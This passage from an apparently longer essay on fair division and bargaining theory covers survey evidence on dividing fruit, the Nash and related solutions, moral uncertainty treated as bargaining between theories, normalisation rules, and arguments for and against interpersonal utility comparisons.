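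The second version was the same except that Smith got only 20 milligrams from each fruit. This multiplies Smith's utilities by 0.4, so a scale-invariant solution must divide the fruit as before. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution still gives Jones eight grapefruit, and 7 per cent of respondents chose that division. Again 82 per cent chose to equalise the amounts of the vitamin, which meant giving Jones four grapefruit and Smith eight. Of the five solutions, only the equal-gain solution fits both results.

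Other respondents read that Jones and Smith differed in their tastes. Jones likes grapefruit very much, would buy any number at up to $1.00 a pound, and detests avocados. Smith likes both fruits equally and would buy either at up to 50 cents a pound, or 20 cents in a second version. The two are in the same income-tax bracket, so it is less likely that Jones would pay more just because he is richer. In another version, they differed in their beliefs. Jones thinks that grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of the vitamin and avocado none, Smith thinks that both contain 50, and nobody knows the truth.

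| What differs | Smith's figure per fruit or pound | Respondents | Six of each fruit for both | Equal benefit | All grapefruit to Jones | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | 50 mg | 163 | 8% | 82% | 2% | 8% |
| Needs | 20 mg | 146 | 4% | 82% | 3% | 11% |
| Needs | 9.1 mg | 52 | 17% | 38% | 12% | 33% |
| Tastes | $0.50 | 122 | 9% | 28% | 35% | 28% |
| Tastes | $0.20 | 102 | 12% | 6% | 47% | 35% |
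| Beliefs | 50 mg | 145 | 34% | 51% | 7% | 8% |

"Equal benefit" means that Jones and Smith get the same amount of the vitamin, that they think they do, or that each would pay the same amount for their share of the fruit.

When the fruit met a need, people were willing to give Smith more of it because Smith benefited less from each piece, but only up to a point. For every extra milligram Smith got, Jones lost 2 milligrams in the first version and 5 in the second. When Smith got only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, Jones lost about 11, and support for equal benefit fell to 38 per cent. People in the hen experiment also abandoned equality when it required too large a sacrifice, although there the better-placed player decided whether to make it.

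When the question was about tastes, the most common answer was to give all the grapefruit to Jones, the person willing to pay more. Yaari and Bar-Hillel read this as fitting the utilitarian solution, but the Nash solution gives the same division. Lowering the price Smith would pay from 50 to 20 cents made giving everything to Jones more popular and almost eliminated support for equal benefit. But the proportion who would give Jones at least eight grapefruit fell from 87 to 75 per cent, so there was no clear shift towards Jones.

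The same numbers led to very different answers depending on whether they described health or enjoyment. A survey can't settle whether needs should count for more than tastes, because that is a moral question. But a bargaining solution that uses only the numbers can't treat needs and tastes differently.

The answers about beliefs are harder to defend. The fruit contains the same amount of the vitamin whoever eats it, which seems like a reason to give each person six of each fruit. But both would be happier if Smith got all the avocados and Jones got most of the grapefruit. About half of the respondents chose the division in which Jones and Smith would each believe they had received 800 milligrams, even though at least one of them must be wrong about the fruit. More than half of a separate group of 44 economists and graduate students, who had several weeks to think about it, chose the same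 division.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel also described a case in which the two recipients could not both prefer another division. An executor has to split a $1,000 estate between two brothers. One is convinced that it is worth $1,200 and the other that it is worth $800, and neither will ever learn what the other got. Of 62 people, 52 per cent gave the brothers $500 each. The other 48 per cent gave $600 to the first and $400 to the second, so that each would think he had received half.

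The questions were hypothetical, and Yaari and Bar-Hillel say they have no evidence that people would divide real goods in the same way. Respondents answered in an examination, which may have encouraged them to look for a calculation instead of consulting their conscience. The list of answers stated how much of the vitamin each person would receive, so the option that gave each of them 800 was easy to spot. Because both recipients start with nothing, we can't tell whether respondents wanted to equalise what Jones and Smith gained or how well off they ended up.

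A last variation suggests that knowing everyone's utilities, and knowing that they represent needs, would not be enough to predict what people find just. Grapefruit now contains only vitamin F and avocado only vitamin G. Smith needs G. Jones needs F, but can use it only with half as much G. The feasible set is the same as in the first problem, including the option of 800 milligrams of useful vitamin each. Of 110 respondents, 37 per cent chose that option, compared with 82 per cent before, while the share choosing 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith rose from 2 to 38 per cent. One of the original options was left out by mistake, but only 8 per cent had chosen it the first time.

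The two problems look different once we consider who can use which fruit. In the new one, Smith has no use for grapefruit, so they both want only the avocados. If Jones takes all the grapefruit and they share the avocados equally, Jones gets 1,200 milligrams and Smith gets 600, which is easy to defend. In the original problem, giving them those same amounts means Jones takes every grapefruit, even though Smith could use them too.

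## Can stakes count without comparing one party with the other?

In the grapefruit and avocados problem, giving Smith all the avocados made sense because Jones had no use for them, so nobody had to compare Smith's gain with Jones's. Something similar is possible when both people want everything but care most about different things.

Suppose Ana and Ben's aunt also left a sailing dinghy. Ana sails every weekend, so the dinghy is worth 10 to her and the piano 1. For Ben, the piano is worth 10 and the dinghy 1. Having both items is worth 11 to either cousin, and having neither is worth 0. The ratio of 10 to 1 comes from each cousin's own choices. Ana, for example, is indifferent between getting the piano for certain and having a 10 per cent chance of getting the dinghy.

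If the cousins toss a fair coin for each item, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. If Ana takes the dinghy and Ben takes the piano, each gets a utility of 10.

### Trading the piano for the dinghy

If the cousins bargain over both items together, the Nash solution picks the trade, because the product of their gains is 100, compared with about 30 for two coin tosses. A lottery can't raise that product. Giving Ana a chance q of the piano as well would change the gains to 10 + q and 10 − 10q, and lower their product to 100 − 90q − 10q². The Kalai-Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian solutions also pick the trade. It gives each cousin 10/11 of the most they could gain.

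Multiplying Ben's utilities by 1,000 does not change what these three solutions choose. The trade is now worth 10 to Ana and 10,000 to Ben, and the coin tosses are worth 5.5 and 5,500, so both still prefer the trade. The utilitarian solution would now give Ben both items, because that totals 11,000 and the trade totals 10,010. The equal-gain solution would give Ana the dinghy and a 99.9 per cent chance of the piano.

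So a scale-invariant solution can give Ben the piano because it matters much more to him than the dinghy does, but not because it would do more for him than for Ana.

This works even if only one cousin has a strong preference between the items. If each item is worth 5.5 to Ana, the Nash and relative utilitarian solutions still give her the dinghy and Ben the piano. She does as well as she would with a coin toss for each item, and he does 4.5 better. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Ben shares this gain because Ana also gets a 29 per cent chance of the piano, which leaves each cousin with about 7.1.

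It doesn't work if both cousins care mainly about the piano. If the piano is worth 10 and the dinghy 1 to each of them, their utilities add up to 11 however they divide the items, so no trade can benefit both. The Nash solution picks a lottery that gives each an expected utility of 5.5, and it would pick the same lottery even if Ben stood to gain a thousand times as much as Ana from each item.

### Agreeing on a rule before the disputes arise

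Often the parties have only one item to bargain over at first. Ana and Ben may quarrel over a piano this year and over something else next year. They don't know what the second item will be, but they can still agree now on how to settle their disputes.

Suppose they expect a long series of disputes, each of which one of them will win. Winning is worth either 1 or 10 to Ana, with equal chances, and the same goes for Ben, independently of her. If they toss a coin every time, each gets an average of 0.5 × 5.5 = 2.75 per dispute. They could instead let the one with the higher stake win and toss a coin only for ties. Ana then faces four equally likely cases:

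- Both stakes are 10. They toss a coin, which is worth 5 to her on average.
- Her stake is 10 and Ben's is 1. She wins and gets 10.
- Her stake is 1 and Ben's is 10. She gets nothing.
- Both stakes are 1. They toss a coin, which is worth 0.5 to her.

Her average is 15.5/4 = 3.875, and so is Ben's. Both do 41 per cent better than with coin tosses, so even two entirely selfish cousins would agree to this rule in advance, provided they trusted each other to report their stakes honestly.

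The rule does compare Ana's number with Ben's, which causes trouble if the numbers are on different scales. If Ben's are always 100 times larger, his stakes are 100 or 1,000 while hers are 1 or 10. Ana then never wins on the raw numbers, and she would refuse the rule because coin tosses would give her 2.75 per dispute. The cousins can fix this by dividing each stake by that cousin's own average, which is 5.5 for Ana and 550 for Ben. Both cousins' stakes then become about 0.18 or 1.82, and both again do 41 per cent better than with coin tosses.

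Dividing by averages can also help when one cousin has large stakes more often. Suppose Ana's stake is 10 in one dispute out of ten, Ben's is 10 in nine out of ten, and their stakes are otherwise 1. Comparing the raw numbers gives Ana an average of about 0.6, less than the 0.95 she would get from coin tosses. If they first divide each stake by its owner's average (1.9 for Ana and 9.1 for Ben), Ana wins whenever her stake is 10, because that is unusual for her. She then gets 1.09 on average, and Ben gets 8.1, compared with 4.55 from coin tosses, so both would accept.

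Each cousin accepts the rule because they expect to do better with it than with coin tosses, judged by their own preferences. Neither has to believe that an average dispute matters equally to both.

Pivato proves a more general result about agreeing in advance. Someone who expects to face an endless series of bargaining problems, and is equally likely to be in any role, such as landlord or tenant, would do best on average under the utilitarian solution. Among scale-invariant solutions, she would do best under the relative utilitarian one, as long as the scale of the stakes is the same on average in every role and independent of the shape of the problem. Pivato acknowledges that these conditions are fairly restrictive. Without them, the best scale-invariant solution may have to weight the roles unequally.

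However, the cousins can't reproduce their rule by applying the relative utilitarian solution to each dispute separately. The solution sets the value of winning at 1 for both of them, whether it is really worth 1 or 10, so it ranks all lotteries equally and they have to break the tie some other way. To do better than tossing a coin, they have to keep track of what their other disputes are worth.

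The parties also have to stick to the agreement. When a dispute is worth 1 to Ana and 10 to Ben, Ana would rather toss a coin than lose. Pivato therefore says that the agreement needs irrevocable commitments and a heavy penalty for breaking them. A continuing relationship might be enough, since a cousin who insists on a coin toss today can expect the other to do the same when their positions are reversed.

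### When the bargainers are moral theories

When Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat moral theories as bargainers, they use the weighted Nash solution, where each theory's exponent is the undecided person's *credence* in it, or how probable they think it is. The person could instead follow the most probable theory, or *maximise expected choiceworthiness* by choosing the option with the highest average value across the theories, weighted by credence. Maximising expected choiceworthiness treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather, but it requires a common scale for the theories.

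Suppose you are 60 per cent confident that eating meat is fine and 40 per cent confident that it is morally as bad as cannibalism. You like vegetarian food almost as much as meat. Ordering the meat is permissible under the most probable theory, but ordering the vegetarian food seems wiser, because you would give up little and might avoid doing something terrible.

"Higher stakes" could mean that the wrong would be larger than the benefit on a common scale, or that the meal matters more by one theory's own standards than by the other's. Eating something on a par with human flesh would be among the worst things most people ever do, while a slightly nicer lunch is trivial according to any theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the Nash solution can reflect only stakes measured by each theory's own standards.

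With only two options, the Nash solution takes no account of how much is at stake. Let q be the probability of ordering meat, and set each theory's utility at 1 for its preferred meal and 0 for the other. If the disagreement point gives each theory its worse option, the Nash solution maximises q^0.6 × (1 − q)^0.4, which is highest at q = 0.6. It therefore recommends ordering meat with a probability of 60 per cent, however serious the possible wrong is. A different disagreement point can change this probability, but the meal's importance compared with other decisions still has no effect.

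Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, finds such a lottery unappealing because it ignores the stakes, and suggests a trade over time instead. If the theory that permits meat is utilitarian, the trade might be to skip meat at this meal in exchange for doing more charity work later. Similarly, someone who always agrees to a friend's choice of vegan restaurant might get to choose the bar.

Stakes can count even in a single decision if it has a third option. Suppose one option has a utility of 1 according to the first theory and 0 according to the second, another has the reverse, and a compromise has 0.7 according to both. The Nash solution picks the compromise for any credence in the first theory between 30 and 70 per cent, because each theory's loss from the compromise is small compared with its loss from the other theory's best option.

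#### How many decisions to combine

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also describe Jenny, who has two decisions to make. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to support homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one but strongly favours using the money to reduce extinction risk. The common-sense theory slightly favours helping the homeless but strongly opposes killing.

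| Jenny's plan | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

This has the same structure as the piano and the dinghy. If Jenny considers the two decisions separately, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each, including the one about killing someone. Each theory then has an expected utility of 0. If she considers them together, the solution is to let the two die and spend the money on extinction risk. This combination gives each theory a utility of 9.

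What Jenny ought to do could therefore depend on how many decisions she chooses to combine. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the *problem of small worlds*. Any bundle smaller than all the decisions she will ever make seems arbitrary, but nobody can combine them all in practice. Maximising expected choiceworthiness on a fixed common scale doesn't have this problem, because it gives the same answers whether she takes the decisions separately or together, as long as the two issues don't affect each other's value.

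Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) propose in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that the options should be all the plans a person can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four plans in the table, so she should consider the two decisions together. But she needn't consider all her future decisions at once, because she can't decide on a plan for the rest of her life.

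This is less arbitrary, but it makes the right answer depend on a person's ability to plan. If Jenny learns about the money only after making the first decision, she may toss a coin over whether to kill someone, while a person with the same moral views who learned about both an hour earlier would not. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open what it takes to be able to decide on a plan.

The problem is less serious for Ana and Ben, because they can choose what to bargain over. Both prefer the trade to two coin tosses, so both have a reason to combine the piano and the dinghy once they notice the opportunity. An arbitrator who has to impose a decision cannot rely on such an agreement and faces the same difficulty as Jenny.

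#### Very small credences in very large stakes

Heiyau, another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's characters, is almost sure that insects can't suffer. But there are about 10 billion billion insects, more than a billion times the number of humans. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, even a very small credence that insects can suffer might lead her to devote almost all her time and money to them. Many people find this *fanatical*, meaning that she bases her actions on a theory she thinks is almost certainly false, because so much would be at stake if it were true.

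The Nash solution is less prone to this. With two options and the same kind of disagreement point as in the meat case, a theory with 1 per cent credence has a 1 per cent chance of getting its way, however many insects there are. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this as an advantage and attribute it to scale invariance.

A bad disagreement point can still produce fanaticism. Suppose Heiyau is 99 per cent confident in a theory on which failing to agree would be 200 times as bad as giving way to the insects. On the other theory, failing to agree would be no worse than not helping the insects at all. The Nash solution then gives the insects everything. As with the starving worker, having more to lose from a breakdown weakens a party's position, and in this case a credence of 99 per cent isn't enough to make up for it.

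The Nash solution resists fanaticism because of the same property that makes it ignore how much more Ben might gain from the piano. This property is attractive when the larger stakes are wild speculation about insects or damnation, but less so when we have good evidence that they are real.

#### A verdict that changed

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, the one that puts theories on a common scale by equalising the spread of their utilities. One reason was the problem of small worlds, and the other concerned compromise. People torn between two charities often want to split their donation, and the Nash solution can support this. But if each theory's utility rises in proportion to the money its charity gets, the solution treats a 60-40 split as no better than a lottery that gives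 the whole donation to one charity with a 60 per cent chance and to the other with a 40 per cent chance. Most people who want to split would not be just as happy with the lottery.

In the 2024 version, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call it an open question which approach is better. Plant tentatively prefers bargaining. They disagree partly about whether fanaticism is a mistake. That question matters less for Ana and Ben, since neither of them is a theory that might be false. The problem of small worlds matters for any scale-invariant solution an arbitrator might use.

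### Making a scale from each party's own utilities

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare bargaining with a version of maximising expected choiceworthiness that builds its common scale from the utilities themselves. *Range normalisation* rescales each party's utilities so that the difference between its best and worst options is 1. *Variance normalisation* rescales them so that their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 1. In both cases, we then add up the rescaled utilities, weighted by credence if the parties are theories, and choose the option with the largest total. The relative utilitarian solution is a form of range normalisation that measures from the disagreement point instead of the worst option.

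Normalisation rules appeal to people who want to add the parties' utilities but have no common unit for them. A party can't gain influence by multiplying its utilities, because normalising them cancels the multiplication. Each party's strong preferences still count for more than its weak ones, so range and variance normalisation would both let Ana and Ben trade the piano for the dinghy. Unlike the Nash solution, these rules don't rank a lottery above both of the outcomes it mixes.

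The two rules can disagree because range depends only on the best and worst options, while variance depends on all of them. Suppose the cousins must choose one of ten holidays together. Ana wants the only sailing trip and is indifferent between the other nine holidays. Ben likes five music courses equally and dislikes the rest equally. Range normalisation treats the sailing trip and the music courses as equally good. Under variance normalisation, the gap between Ana's preferred holiday and the others is 3.3, while Ben's gap is 2, so they go sailing.

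The result shouldn't depend on whether the travel agent lists a course's dates separately, but here it does. Suppose the five music courses are the same course on five dates. If we list them as a single option, each cousin likes one holiday out of six, their gaps are equal, and Ana loses her advantage. One could argue that her advantage is fair because Ben has five chances of getting what he wants and she has only one, but that count also depends on how the dates are listed.

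#### The proposal nobody would choose

Range normalisation has a related problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Abdullah, who has to choose between grant proposals and is unsure whether all animals matter morally or only humans. Suppose he has equal credence in both views and uses range normalisation. The last two columns of the table show each proposal's total when each view is scaled from 0 to 1, first without the rat experiments and then with them.

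| Proposal | All animals matter | Only humans matter | Total for three proposals | Total for four proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 | 1.40 | 1.83 |
| Migraine experiments on rats | −50 | 0 | | 0.00 |

If the rat experiments are not an option, Abdullah should fund disease eradication. If someone proposes them, he should switch to cash, even though neither view ranks them above any other proposal. The rat experiments are so bad according to the first view that they increase its range from 10 to 70. The differences between the other three proposals are then small relative to that range, so the humans-only view determines the choice. Variance normalisation leads to the same switch.

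The Nash solution can also switch from disease eradication to cash when the rat proposal is added. This happens if the disagreement point consists of each view's worst available option, because the rat proposal lowers that point for the first view. For both approaches, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring any option that is worse than another option for one party and no better for the other party when setting the scale or the disagreement point. Abdullah then funds disease eradication with or without the rat proposal.

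Even with the remedy, adding an option that somebody might sensibly choose can still change the result. Suppose the aunt also left a house, worth 9 to Ana and 489 to Ben. The best possible result is now worth 20 for Ana and 500 for Ben. The piano is 5 per cent of her maximum and 2 per cent of his, so range normalisation gives Ana the piano as well as the dinghy, while Ben gets the house. The Nash solution gives the same division. Ben still values the piano ten times as much as the dinghy, but the house has made the piano a small part of his maximum.

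This seems much more reasonable than the effect of the rat proposal. Ben gets a house, and letting Ana have the piano is a small concession in return. But suppose he already owns an equally good house that isn't part of the estate. The arbitrator could ignore that house and give him the piano, or count it as one of his benefits and give the piano to Ana. Neither normalisation rule determines which possessions, options or past decisions to include. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd objects that the Nash approach likewise needs a principled theory of where one choice ends and the next begins. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that normalised versions of maximising expected choiceworthiness share the problem.

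A very broad set of options, such as everything that could ever happen to a person, would make the scale more stable but much harder to work out. The worst thing that could happen to Ana also seems a strange basis for deciding who gets a piano.

### One piano and nothing else

Now suppose Ana and Ben have only the piano to divide, with no dinghy, house or future disputes. Each cousin's utilities have only two values, one for having the piano and one for not having it. We can always rescale these to 1 and 0, and without a third value for comparison, we can't tell whether the difference between them is large or small for that person. Ana's utilities therefore look the same as Ben's. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both select a fair coin toss, while range and variance normalisation rank every lottery equally.

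An arbitrator who measures each party's stake against something outside the dispute, such as a promotion, is still comparing one party with the other. In the earlier example, the piano was worth a tenth of a promotion to Ana and six tenths of one to Ben. Giving Ben the piano for this reason treats a promotion as worth the same to both of them. If Ana's promotion would transform her life and Ben's would only give him a new job title, Ana could still gain more from the piano than Ben.

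When the cousins had many disputes, dividing by averages didn't require this assumption, because each of them gave way on small matters in exchange for more on large ones. Ana could check from her own preferences that the rule was good for her. If there is only one dispute, she loses the piano and gets nothing in return.

She might have agreed to such a rule years ago, before she knew what she and Ben would quarrel about. But nobody asked her, and a hypothetical agreement doesn't compensate her for the piano now. If Ben's larger stake is a reason for her to give way, it must be because he would gain more than she would lose, and we can't tell that from their preferences taken separately.

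## What comparison would justify giving way to the larger stakes?

We can write the case for Ana letting Ben have the piano as an argument with three premises:

1. We can measure both cousins' gains from the piano on one scale.
2. On that scale, Ben's gain is larger.
3. If only one of two people can have something, it ought to go to the one who would gain more.

If all three are true, Ben ought to get the piano. Economists who think nobody can compare Ana's utilities with Ben's reject the first premise. Accepting that premise isn't enough to justify giving Ben the piano, because the equal-gain solution also uses a common scale and gives Ana the better odds.

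In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) starts with the example of a ticket to a Mozart concert that he can't use and wants to give to a friend. He would ask which friend would enjoy the concert most, not which is happiest in general. For the argument about the piano, we likewise need to compare the cousins' gains in utility (a unit comparison), but not their overall levels of utility (a level comparison). Their utilities must therefore share a unit but need not share a zero point.

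Comparing levels can still help us find the common unit. Suppose Ana without the piano is exactly as well off as Ben with a cold, and Ana with the piano is exactly as well off as Ben in good health. Then the piano does as much for Ana as getting rid of the cold does for Ben. Ben's choices between lotteries show how much getting rid of the cold matters to him compared with getting the piano. The two matches connect the cousins' scales, just as the freezing and boiling points of water connect Celsius and Fahrenheit. Harsanyi concludes that anyone who accepts von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities and comparisons of levels must also accept comparisons of gains.

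### Where could a common scale come from?

#### An arbitrator's preferences

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived a weighted sum of people's utilities from conditions on the preferences of someone judging for society as a whole. If the cousins and their arbitrator all meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and the arbitrator is indifferent between two options whenever both cousins are, the result, known as Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, follows in four steps.

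1. The arbitrator's utility for an outcome depends only on the cousins' utilities for it. Otherwise, the arbitrator could prefer one of two outcomes between which both cousins are indifferent.
2. If we toss a fair coin between two outcomes, Ana's utility for the toss is halfway between her utilities for the outcomes. The same is true of Ben and of the arbitrator.
3. So whenever the cousins' utilities move to a halfway point, the arbitrator's does too, and the same holds for other odds. This requires a formula of the form wA × uA + wB × uB, plus a constant.
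4. If the arbitrator also prefers any option that is better for one cousin and no worse for the other, both weights are positive.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. An arbitrator who cares a thousand times more about Ana than about Ben can meet every condition. If a clerk writes Ben's utility for the piano as 100 instead of 1, the arbitrator can keep the same preferences by dividing Ben's weight by 100.

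The theorem does require the arbitrator to be consistent. In the earlier example, the piano was worth 1 to Ana and 10 to Ben, and the dinghy was worth 10 to Ana and 1 to Ben. An arbitrator who is indifferent about who gets the piano must be giving Ana's units ten times the weight of Ben's. The same arbitrator must then think it a hundred times as valuable to give the dinghy to Ana as to Ben. An arbitrator who finds this absurd has a reason to reconsider their indifference about the piano, but the theorem doesn't determine which judgement to change.

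In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for adding up well-being, which earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had taken for granted. Sen, among others, doubted that Harsanyi's theorem is about well-being, because it adds up numbers that represent choices between lotteries. We would need a further argument that these numbers measure how good an outcome is for a person. According to Harsanyi, whether the weights on different people's numbers have an objective basis or express a value judgement depends on how much we know about the people involved.

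#### Imagining being either cousin

Suppose Claire knows both cousins well. She imagines living as each of them, with that cousin's tastes and circumstances instead of her own, and considers two lotteries:

- an equal chance of being Ana with the piano or Ben without it
- an equal chance of being Ana without the piano or Ben with it

If Claire prefers the second lottery, her utility function assigns a larger gain to Ben than to Ana. Harsanyi uses lotteries of this form to compare two gains for the same person, and the algebra is the same when the gains belong to different people.

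Someone else might choose the other lottery. Harsanyi answers this objection with an *extended utility function*, whose inputs are a person's situation and the characteristics that shape the person's tastes, such as genes, education and experience. He assumes that these characteristics explain every difference between people's utility functions, so the extended function is the same for everyone. Claire can only estimate it and will sometimes be wrong, especially about people from a different culture. But an estimate can be wrong only if there is a fact that it gets wrong, and Harsanyi concludes that such comparisons can be mistaken without being meaningless.

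This works only if the extended function describes something besides choices, such as how satisfied people feel. Choices alone can't fix its unit, because if we multiplied the function by ten for everyone with Ben's characteristics, it would still correctly predict everything they choose. If it describes only choices, it just records which life Claire would rather have, and her neighbour may disagree.

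Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, shares Harsanyi's view that ethics would have little content if we couldn't compare utilities. In *Natural Justice*, he suggests that people in the same society come to share preferences about being one person or another because they learn them from how others settle disputes. This would explain why two of Ana's aunts might agree, without any theory, that the piano would do more for Ben. It would also make their standard for comparing utilities a product of their society's history. Binmore argues that such standards, given time to adapt to a type of dispute, end up supporting what the parties would have agreed to by bargaining. If he is right, they couldn't be used to criticise the bargain.

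#### Counting noticeable differences

Frank and Ted teach economics in a department with one reserved parking space. Frank uses a wheelchair and Ted can walk. Ted would probably agree that Frank should have the space, yet both would still teach students that comparing people's utilities has no scientific basis. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) use this example in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* to argue that economists overlook a kind of evidence they could use.

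The evidence comes from the limits of perception, such as our inability to taste a single grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. A *just noticeable difference* is the smallest change that a person detects with a given reliability, usually 75 per cent of the time in experiments. The psychologist Duncan Luce applied this idea to preferences in 1956. In his theory, a person prefers x to y only if the utility difference u(x) − u(y) exceeds a threshold δ. Multiplying the person's utilities by ten also multiplies δ by ten, so the number of δ-sized steps between two outcomes stays the same. Suppose having the piano is 5 noticeable steps better than not having it for Ana, and 12 steps better for Ben. If every step counts equally, Ben's gain is larger.

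The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that every step should count equally, which he considered a first principle that nobody could prove. Argenziano and Gilboa derive it from a condition they call consistency, under which society prefers a change that affects only one person exactly when that person does. They assume that society also has a single threshold. Raising Ana's utility by exactly one of her steps must then raise society's utility by exactly one of its own steps, and the same goes for Ben, so society values a step for either of them equally.

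Ng (2024), in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, reaches the same result from a condition about majorities: a change is an improvement if at least half the people notice that they are better off and the rest don't notice that they are worse off. With two people, one person is half, so a gain that Ana barely notices outweighs a loss that Ben just fails to notice. The same holds if Ana and Ben swap places, so a barely noticeable change must count the same for both.

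Both derivations assume that one person's barely noticeable improvement deserves the same weight as anyone else's. But a person who notices more differences doesn't necessarily care more. Ben's trained ear might distinguish twenty pianos that all sound the same to Ana, who might still get more joy from any of them. Argenziano and Gilboa raise a similar problem about two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary, to be shared between a connoisseur and a novice. Counting barely noticeable improvements gives the connoisseur the better bottle, although the connoisseur probably learned to appreciate wine by being lucky enough to drink good bottles before. They reply that a model with more than one period could favour the novice, who may learn to enjoy wine more. That may be true, but the case for the novice then depends on future enjoyment rather than on whose turn it is.

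Argenziano and Gilboa think age and health could stand in for people's thresholds, which would be enough to justify reserved spaces for disabled drivers. They don't propose measuring everyone's thresholds. They also point out that people would find it hard to cheat to get more weight in the comparison. Someone can easily pretend not to notice a difference, but this lowers their weight. To raise it, they would have to reliably detect differences they don't perceive, which nobody can do.

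A model based on perception doesn't have to compare the parties' gains, though. In *Bargaining via Weber's law*, Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024) suppose that each bargainer tolerates offers that fall short of a target by up to a fixed percentage of the gain the target would bring. If these percentages are small, the bargainers end up close to the weighted Nash solution, in which the less tolerant party gets the larger exponent. If Ana tolerates a shortfall of 1 per cent and Ben 3 per cent, she gets the piano with a probability of about 75 per cent, and this would be the same if Ben's gain were a thousand times larger.

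#### Willingness to pay

Prices are much easier to observe than thresholds. Suppose Ana would pay $500 for the piano and Ben would pay $2,000. These amounts are in the same unit, and both cousins know what else they could buy with the money. When people have similar wealth and uses for money, such amounts are reasonable evidence of whose gain is larger.

Willingness to pay is poor evidence of who has more at stake when the parties' wealth differs. Suppose Ana has $100,000 and would pay $2,000 for a piano, while Ben has $10,000 and would pay only $500. If utility is the natural logarithm of wealth for both of them, the piano is worth about 0.020 to Ana and 0.051 to Ben. Ben's gain is about two and a half times Ana's, although he would pay only a quarter as much. But this correction for wealth assumes that doubling their wealth would do as much for Ana as for Ben. That assumption already compares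 their units of utility, so the comparison can't come from money alone.

Argenziano and Gilboa point out that, without a correction, a competitive market leads to an allocation that maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with weights that tend to be larger for people who have more. In one version of their model, where everyone is equally sensitive to proportional changes in savings, each person's weight equals their savings. They call this "one dollar one vote". Analysts of climate policy sometimes use such weights on purpose, because under equal weights the best policy would include an immediate transfer of wealth from rich regions to poor ones, whatever happened to the climate.

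#### Feelings, needs and the sceptics

Ng thinks we can compare feelings directly, at least in extreme cases. You would much rather be bitten by a harmless ant than thrown into boiling water. Most people would agree that this preference is at least a hundred times stronger than Ng's preference for not being bitten by such an ant. The comparison is meaningful even though it would be hard to say whether the right number is a thousand or a million.

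In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that there is no way to compare two people's satisfactions, because introspection doesn't let one person measure what another feels. Ng replies that a difficulty in practice doesn't make comparison impossible in principle, and likens the economists' position to that of behaviourists, who banned talk of thoughts and feelings until researchers in psychology found that they couldn't do without it. Harsanyi also thinks that sceptics have exaggerated the difficulty of comparing ordinary pleasures and misfortunes, but accepts that some cases are hard. For example, if a group of people claim to get great joy from very obscure abstract art, an outsider may never be able to tell whether they do or are deceiving themselves.

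Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, makes a different sceptical argument, against the theory that a person's well-being consists in getting what they prefer, whatever it feels like. He argues that if this theory is right, the only way to compare people's well-being is range normalisation, which sets everyone's worst possibility at 0 and best at 1, and that this method is unfair. Suppose Ben's idea of a perfect life is a piano and a garden, while Ana's includes a private orchestra and a fleet of yachts. The piano might then be worth 0.5 to Ben and 0.01 to Ana, even if they would enjoy it equally. Hausman concludes that well-being must be something other than getting what one prefers. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replies that Hausman fails to show that range normalisation is the only method,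 and that his reasoning could also undermine other plausible accounts of what is good for people.

Even if Hausman is right, we may still be able to compare happiness or needs. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) measure a person's stake in a decision by how it affects their interests, which include all of human flourishing and not just money. On their view, feeling strongly about an issue doesn't by itself give someone a larger stake. This suits Ben's case, because an arbitrator can check whether he will lose half his pupils without having to measure his feelings. The main objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as a need and how much weight each need gets. Ben may care more about playing late at night than about his income, and a list of needs that ignores this would overrule him about his own life.

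No single method can replace the others, but they fail for different reasons. If Ben would lose income he needs, would play every day and would offer a larger share of his wealth than Ana would, several measures suggest that he has more at stake. It would be strange to disregard all of this evidence because no single measure is exact.

### How exact does the comparison have to be?

Economists had mostly considered only the cases where utilities are fully comparable or not comparable at all. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, examined the cases in between. His best-known example is the burning of Rome. We can say that Nero gained less from the fire than the other Romans lost in total without knowing exactly how to convert his utility into theirs.

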